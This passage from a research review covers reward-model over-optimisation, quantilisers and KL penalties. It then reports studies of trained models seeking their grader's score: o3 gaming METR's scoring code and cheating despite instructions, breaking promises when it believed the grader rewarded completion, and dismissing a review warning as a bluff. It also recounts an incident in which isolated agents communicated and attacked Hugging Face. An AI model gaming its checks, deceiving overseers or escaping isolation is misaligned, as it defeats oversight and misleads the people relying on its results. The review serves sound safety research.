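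They used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. To compare the two, they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the starting model. If the starting model gives output $x$ the probability $Q(x)$ and the optimised system gives it $P(x)$, the KL divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Divergence is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms. A system that draws only from the better half of its usual answers doubles the probability of each of those answers, so its divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

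Best-of-n sampling has a simple formula. An answer that outscores a fraction $u$ of the starting model's answers becomes $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely to come out, and averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n$ = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or 5.91 nats. For the best of sixteen it is 1.84.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the starting model's average gold score be 0. The table gives the curves that fitted the gold scores. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak.

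| Method | Gold score | Distance $d$ at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\alpha/\beta$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The best-of-n score peaks at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, which one caption in the paper wrongly gives as the highest score itself. On these curves, best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times.

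Suppose, using invented constants for best-of-n, that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from only 16 already gives 0.99, so most of the benefit comes early. Serious harm would take a far larger search, since the score doesn't fall back to 0 until the system chooses from about 200 billion answers.

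Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it on up to 60,000. The pattern holds for averages over many questions but may not appear in a single one. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of ten answers, a description of a tornado highest out of 100, and a pothole highest out of 30,000. The gold model scored the tornado far lower than the sponge, but the pothole slightly higher.

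Larger proxies and more training data both allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so KL divergence is useful for comparing amounts of optimisation only within a single method.

The fall in the gold score also helps identify the kind of error in the proxy, because independent, normally distributed errors would not cause a fall, as the worked example without exploits showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on.

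They also estimated the benefit of replacing the proxy during training. Suppose trainers collect fresh labels $k$ times and cover an equal share of the distance with each new proxy. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

This curve peaks $k$ times further out and $k$ times higher than the original. Using four proxies in succession would therefore allow four times the improvement of using one. That would support the strategy of improving the grader as the actor improves, but the formula is extrapolated from single runs, and Gao and colleagues say it must fail beyond some value of $k$.

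### Two ways to press less hard

A designer who expects the curve to turn down can limit the search. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser does this and comes with a guarantee. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in a base distribution that the designer trusts, such as the things people would do. A quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of this distribution, so it makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that the score leaves out, then

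$$E_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,E_D[c]$$

If people's plans do \$5 of hidden damage on average, a plan drawn at random from the tenth the grader scores highest does at most \$50 on average, and one from the top thousandth at most \$5,000. These limits hold however wrong the grader's scores are.

A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* restates Taylor's second result. If a designer knows only that the average hidden harm under the base distribution is below some limit, no method offers a better guarantee than quantilization. *When to use quantilization* connects this result to the assumption that whatever the score omits can only be bad.

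The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe and applies to each draw separately. If one base plan in a million is catastrophic, a single draw from the top thousandth has at most a one in a thousand chance of picking such a plan. Over a thousand such draws, the chance of picking at least one could be 63 per cent. People's past plans may also be a poor base for something nobody has done before. Shah made the same point about agents that consider only a few plans.

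Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. The answer the grader picks from sixteen therefore does, on average, at most sixteen times as much hidden harm as the starting model's answers, however bad the grader is.

The second method is the KL penalty, which engineers commonly use when they train language models on human preferences. With $U(x)$ as the grader's score and $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty, training aims for the highest value of

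$$E_P[U] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

and the ideal result is a model with $P(x)$ proportional to $Q(x)\,e^{U(x)/\lambda}$. A small $\lambda$ lets high-scoring answers dominate, while a large one keeps the model close to where it started.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising distance from the starting model improved the gold score no more than stopping early would have. At any given distance, runs with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, although the penalised runs had higher proxy scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

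The penalty also gives a weaker guarantee than a quantiliser. A quantiliser limits how much the probability of any action can increase. KL divergence is an average, so it may barely change when a very rare answer becomes far more likely.

### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this matters. They write the grader's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential decline. Formally, the chance $\bar F(x)$ of exceeding $x$ satisfies

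$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Distributions without this property, such as the normal, are light-tailed.

They prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some model has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the true value is light-tailed, a model that close to the starting model gains almost no true value, so its extra score comes from errors. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true value.

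To construct such a model, take the answers that score above some large threshold $t$ and raise their combined probability to $c/t$. These answers add at least about $c$ to the average score, since each is worth more than $t$. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average score by 10 by giving answers that score above 10,000 once in a thousand times instead of once in a trillion. Its KL divergence from the original model is then about 0.02 nats, or about 0.0003 if the threshold is a million instead. In both cases it still gives its old answers at least 99.9 per cent of the time. If the chance of a score above $t$ is instead $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, the same improvement requires about 10 nats at the first threshold, and raising the threshold doesn't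 reduce that.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it probably would in some common arrangements, such as when engineers fix the KL divergence. A model can then raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme, without necessarily increasing the divergence, and may sacrifice the quality of its ordinary answers to do so. A grader with a maximum score prevents this failure. The rubric reward described at the beginning can't exceed 1, so no single answer can dominate the average, although a judge can still overlook a wrong dose. Capping the score causes other problems when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

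Their second main result is more hopeful. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors also matters in settings that don't involve KL divergence. Suppose a system picks at random among all answers that score above a threshold, which is quantilising with $q$ equal to the chance of passing it. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently heavier tails than the true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to where it started, because almost every answer that passes does so through error. A quantiliser with a very small $q$ may therefore do no better on average than its base distribution. With very light-tailed errors, the average true value keeps rising as the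 threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each. With the larger model, they also scored 16,000 strings written by a chat model and searched for inputs that the reward model would overrate. The scores for the chat model's text looked roughly normal. A chat model that used the best adversarial input 1 per cent of the time would move 13.35 nats from its starting point and gain only about 0.02 in average score. This suggests light tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible strings.

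Light-tailed, independent errors can't produce the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors aren't independent, and that large ones tend to occur in bad answers. They give an example in which the true value is standard normal and the grader makes normal errors with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, but is exact otherwise. The errors average zero at every true value, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives an average true value of 0. They also say that better searches might still find heavy-tailed errors, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them. In either case, they conclude, the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

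### Proxies that no one can hack

Instead of limiting the optimisation, a designer might look for a proxy that is safe to optimise without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

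$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If there are none, no improvement in the proxy can ever make the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, raising the proxy reward never leaves the owner worse off, provided the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much.

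Even the first proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward is the same for every policy. The reason is that average reward is a weighted sum,

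$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function thus points in some direction in the space of these counts. When two rewards point in different directions, however slightly, some small change in the counts goes up along one and down along the other. Policies that mix their actions can make small changes in any direction the environment permits, so one of them will make that change.

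A proxy can still be hacked when only policies that are nearly optimal for it are considered, because those policies can still vary slightly in every direction. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always some useful proxy that differs from the true reward and can't be hacked.

The theorem relies on a very strict definition of hackability, so it does not by itself settle the dispute against those who train with an imperfect reward. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks one pair of policies wrongly, even if no training run would ever go from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, noting that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They conclude that learned rewards are a way to train a policy in a controlled setting, and that people should then check the policy before using it. This is closer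 to Turner's position than to a demand for perfect graders.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking than Skalse's, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it the same way. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and optimising it counts as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below the base policy's. If the starting model is the base policy, nothing on the gold-score curves would count as hacking until the whole gain had been lost, because a model just past its peak is still better than it was before training.

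### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model on people's choices between answers. The method relies on the formula for the ideal result of a KL penalty, which can be solved for the score:

$$U(x) = \lambda\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} + \text{constant}$$

Any language model is therefore optimal for some implied reward. DPO adjusts the model until this implied reward ranks preferred answers above rejected ones.

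Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this avoids the problem. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. For all three methods, the models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Many runs with weak penalties peaked in the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score.

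The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, whereas the largest deteriorated little or not at all when trained with IPO. Correcting for the known tendency to write longer and longer answers did not remove the effect. GPT-4 is an imperfect grader, so some of the apparent rise or fall could reflect its preferences.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data leaving too much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a question has three possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the data contain one person who preferred the first to the second and another who preferred the second to the first. Under DPO, a model fits these data best when it gives the first two answers equal probability, however small. It can therefore fit just as well while almost always giving the third answer, which nobody judged. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible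 answers, and training can shift probability towards the ones nobody judged.

For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy in predicting people's choices also had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. Plesner and colleagues found something similar with their medical judges. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor guide to how well a grader will work once training starts to produce different answers.

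### How much optimisation the data support

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given question. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats, the average gain over the starting model is at most

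$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part that contains $M$ follows from counting. The comparisons include at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the question, and they give no information about any other answers. No method can do better than finding the best of those $2pM$, and the highest of $N$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. The limit on KL divergence works similarly, since a method allowed $K$ nats can do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ draws.

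If 1 per cent of answers suit a given question, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations, and optimising beyond about 2.6 nats brings no further benefit. With 500 times as many comparisons (300,000), the limits rise to 4.2 standard deviations and 8.7 nats, so the possible gain slightly less than doubles.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gold score grew in line with the proposed law, $\sqrt{\log M}$, which accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 57 per cent for growth in proportion to $M$. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted almost as well as the proposed law, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly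 better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies trained on exact labels, statistical tests favoured the square root.

The evidence is therefore good for slow growth but weaker for this exact formula. The gold model again stood in for people, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model against the proxies. They only selected or reweighted answers from an existing model. Their theory also puts an upper limit on the gain but does not explain the fall, because the proxy in their proof gives each answer its correct expected value. Extra optimisation against such a proxy is wasted but does no harm on average.

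### Selectors, training signals and agents with aims

For a grader that selects among finished answers, these results support a moderate search. The gold score rises fastest over the first few answers, where the cap on hidden harm is also lowest. Because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, engineers need another source of judgement to decide when to stop, such as people who mark a sample of the selected answers. The sample lets engineers estimate the average but not find the rarest failures. A failure that lowers the score by 100 standard deviations but occurs once in 100,000 answers lowers the average by only 0.001 standard deviations.

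Engineers also need to limit optimisation when they use a grader for training, but for a different reason. Training past the peak changes the model itself, so they have to go back to an earlier version, whereas best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged and they can just reduce $n$. The decline under reinforcement learning and DPO supports Shah's warning that a grader's errors can do harm through training alone, even if the model isn't trying to raise its score. It doesn't support the stronger claim that training needs a grader without exploitable errors, because training with each of these flawed graders improved the model up to some point.

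Neither kind of experiment shows how an agent like value-child would behave. In best-of-n sampling, a short program picks the highest-scoring answer, and the language model that writes the answers needn't prefer one to another. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm pushes the model towards high scores whatever the model is trying to do. Suppose one model writes long answers out of habit, because training rewarded length, while another writes them because it has worked out that the grader gives them higher scores. Both get the same proxy and gold scores, so they lie at the same point on the curve, although Turner's argument is about the difference between them.

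One result hints that the models in the first study were not deliberately exploiting flaws in the grader. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. If the models had been searching for flaws, the larger one should have found more. This is weak evidence, because the study compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. An experiment on Turner's question would have to give a capable model a chance to raise its score at the expense of the task, and record whether it does so.

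## Do trained models come to pursue the score? 2024–2026

Turner advised designers not to build agents that pursue a grader's verdict, but designers may not fully control what their agents pursue. If ordinary reinforcement learning turns models into grader-optimisers, the models will search for errors in their graders, and developers will need robust graders after all. Researchers have caught many recent models reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways nobody intended, but they disagree about what the models are aiming for.

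### Three explanations of reward hacking

Suppose a coding model gets a faulty program past its tests by skipping the difficult ones. It may be repeating a habit that training rewarded in similar tasks, without considering how its work will be graded. Or it may have a general aim of scoring well, and skip tests because it expects this to raise its score. It may also have another goal, such as avoiding retraining or gaining influence later, and treat a high score as a way to achieve it.

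*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition excludes the habit but includes both kinds of aim. A terminal reward-seeker wants approval for its own sake, and an instrumental one wants it for some further purpose. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of an AI that wants many paperclips to exist in the long run. It will probably act so that training selects it, because it can produce more paperclips if people deploy it widely. Training could therefore favour this AI as much as one that simply wants a high score.

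Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by changing the model's beliefs in two ways. They could convince it that the grader now fails any program with skipped tests and instead rewards an arbitrary feature, such as single quotation marks. They could also leave the grader unchanged and convince the model that its score won't affect its future.

| Why the model skips tests | If it believes the grader fails skipped tests and rewards single quotation marks | If it believes its score won't affect its future |
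|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps skipping tests | Keeps skipping tests |
| General aim of scoring well | Stops skipping and uses single quotation marks | Keeps skipping tests |
| Another aim that a high score serves | Stops skipping and uses single quotation marks | Has no reason to skip tests |

Both changes require the model to believe what researchers tell it, and a capable model may suspect a test. Researchers have managed to change what the grader rewards, in some versions, but have made much less progress in telling the two kinds of aim apart.

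In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues investigated the extreme case, in which language models tamper with their reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model might eventually try to take control of the reward process.

### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Most involve o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program and compared the program's output with a known correct answer. The program found the answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and stopped the system from measuring the real running time.

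An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's collections of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. In one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program, although the tasks may also have been harder. METR probably missed some cases of cheating.

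o3 could often recognize that users wouldn't approve of its cheating. After o3 planned one of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. When METR added instructions to solve the task as intended or not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR notes that o3 could probably detect that this scenario was contrived. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid for good scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

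This evidence rules out the explanation that o3 misunderstood the task, but it doesn't show whether o3 cheated from habit or to get a high score. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in these evaluations, so the behaviour must come from something it learned in training. In a task based on a programming contest, o3 often assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. There were none, which points to habit. METR counted this behaviour as reward hacking because o3 seemed likely to have learned it in training.

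A small replication points the other way. In a one-week project for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, a participant gave o3 one of the same tasks, and it cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference. When the participant added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. A model that cares about its score would respond mainly to a warning about its result, rather than to clearer instructions about what the user wanted. But ten runs is a small sample, a language model judged which runs involved cheating, and a habit of cheating could also be sensitive to a word like "disqualification".

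Reinforcement learning seems to encourage cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model with more reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. R1-Zero cheated substantially more often. Reinforcement learning could have caused this by teaching it particular tricks or a general interest in its score, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two.

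By 2026, cheating had become common enough to make METR's measurements unreliable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

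| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of what the model can do. The reason for the cheating makes little difference to anyone who relies on these scores, because cheating out of habit can distort a measurement as much as a deliberate attempt to score well.

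### What motivated the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the technical reports published in August. An earlier account in The Decoder, a news site, described the break-in as an attempt to steal the evaluation's solutions.

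METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came to a different conclusion. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than by the answers.

The agents worked together for days to learn about the scorer and changed their approach as they learned more, which is hard to explain as a habit of taking whatever shortcut is at hand. An agent that wanted a high score and couldn't get it honestly would have reason to do this. The behaviour resembles the deliberate search for a grader's errors that Turner and Baker had expected from a grader-optimiser, although these agents were also working on tasks that called for hacking.

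Another of METR's findings fits less well with the idea that agents pursue their own scores. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would do this only if it had little chance of passing anyway or expected the group's discoveries to help it later. Otherwise, it must have cared about something else, such as the other agents' success. METR inferred the agents' motives from their messages and written reasoning. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and these were often unreliable.

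METR has since called on AI companies to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, including which motives drove them and how training produced those motives.

### More thoughts about grading

Turner expected his rubbish-collecting AI to ignore its reward button because training had never strengthened any thoughts about reward. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined whether this held for o3, using versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities, before any safety training.

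Researchers looked for metagaming, their term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario it is in. In one scenario, for instance, the model wondered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for a requirement. Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although training had included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't account for the increase, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

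Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout this part of training. Training can therefore reinforce thinking about the grader even when the model seldom exploits it, perhaps because guessing what the hidden tests check also helps it solve tasks honestly. This weakens the comparison with the rubbish-collecting AI.

A model can think about a grader without wanting its approval. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of whether a model puts the user's request or the grader's reward first. The user asks for one kind of number, odd or even, and a stray piece of data in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards the other kind. Late in training, o3 followed this hint more often than it had earlier if the data was labelled "reward", "score" or "grade", but not if it was labelled "cost" or "loss", so it was not just following any hint. It sometimes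 followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. When warned that a person would review its reasoning, it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

In the number test, the model can see the hint and may suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, avoided this by changing the model's beliefs through training. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as style guides and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python code, while users prefer a longer way that uses loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

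Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader prefers $f$ and the other party prefers the alternative. Let $R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$ be how often the other copy uses $f$, with the preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose one copy writes compact lists 70 per cent of the time when it thinks the grader rewards them, and the other 40 per cent of the time when it thinks only users want them. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that writes compact lists from habit would do so equally often in both cases, so its gap would be zero.

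The documents must describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's, because a model may otherwise assume that everyone wants the same thing. If it learned only that the grader liked compact lists, it might write them because it expected users to like them too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four versions of o3, saved from early to late in the same kind of training Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They used three points of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions weren't just more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear in short programming tasks but mixed in some longer ones.

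They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task completed.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
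|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when it believed that the grader rewarded completion as when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version's odds were nearly 70 times as high. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it had seen any documents, so the larger effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour in that condition depended on what it thought would score well. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify records, gave a similar result.

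The method was also used on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, both of which had learned to edit the tests that marked their programs. After that training, the average gap in the grader's favour on compact lists rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, and compact lists have nothing to do with it, so learning to edit tests would not by itself give the models a reason to respond more to the grader's preferences about lists.

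This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce something more general than a set of habits, but the main result comes from one training run of one model, before safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but in three of four sets of tasks it indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

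They also cite results from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that don't rely on invented documents. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. Its success in training had therefore depended partly on that representation.

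### An aim in itself or a means to another

None of these experiments shows why a model pursues a high score. A participant in the discussion of the number test argued that only a model that cares about reward for its own sake would follow such an obvious hint, because a model with a secret long-term aim would be foolish to reveal its misalignment for so little gain.

The test's author replied that such a model might see no risk. Developers rarely retrain a model heavily because it cheats in a toy problem, and o3 had not yet had any training that punished it for seeming misaligned. A model with another aim could also pursue reward out of habit, without thinking about that aim each time. The author concluded that nobody could tell which kind of reward-seeker o3 was. Its reasoning about what the developers wanted it to think was so long and tangled that it could support almost any interpretation.

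Some evidence counts against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily pushes models towards further aims. Many such aims would give a model a reason to protect itself, gather resources, deceive people or resist oversight. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) measured how often the open model OLMo-3 showed such behaviour as it trained on tasks with verifiable rewards. The rate rose from 25.0 to 46.1 per cent in roughly the first 200 steps, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. In a preliminary comparison of a larger version, the rate fell from about 36 to 22 per cent. A model could have such an aim and hide it, but the behaviour measured here did not keep growing with more training.

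### Score-seeking or habits

The habit explanation alone can't account for the late versions of o3, whose behaviour changed with their beliefs about the grader. But nobody has shown that any of these models has a high score as its main or only aim, as Turner's grader-optimiser does. How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task, and even within programming, the late version's preference for the grader was much stronger in some tasks than in others. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some kinds of situation but not others.

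That fits Turner's account of values, and he had expected capable agents to care about reward to some degree. A model could pursue a high score when writing code that a program will test, and hardly take graders into account when someone asks it for advice. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT replies they sampled. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles an aim to do well in training and evaluations.

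Safety training reduces metagaming in some situations but not in others. In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of runs in the late version of o3 to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a third scenario, where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Even the large improvement in the first scenario is ambiguous, because the model may have learned to keep its thoughts about grading out of its written reasoning.

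Turner's theory of values can therefore accommodate these results, but his practical advice is harder to follow. A model that values a high score only in tasks like those it trained on still has a reason to look for errors in the grader whenever it does such tasks, and developers increasingly want models to do them. METR worries in particular about using models to automate alignment research. Progress in making AI more capable is often easy to measure, for example by how fast a program runs. Progress in alignment is harder to measure, so a model that works for the score could produce misleading alignment research even if it is useful for improving capabilities.

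## Can training with a faulty grader still produce good values? 2024–2026

Instead of relying on a robust grader, Turner proposed training with an imperfect one and still ending up with a system that has good values. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of this idea on language models. They examine what else a model learns when a faulty grader rewards it for cheating, and whether trainers can change what else it learns without fixing the grader.

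### How cheating on tests spreads

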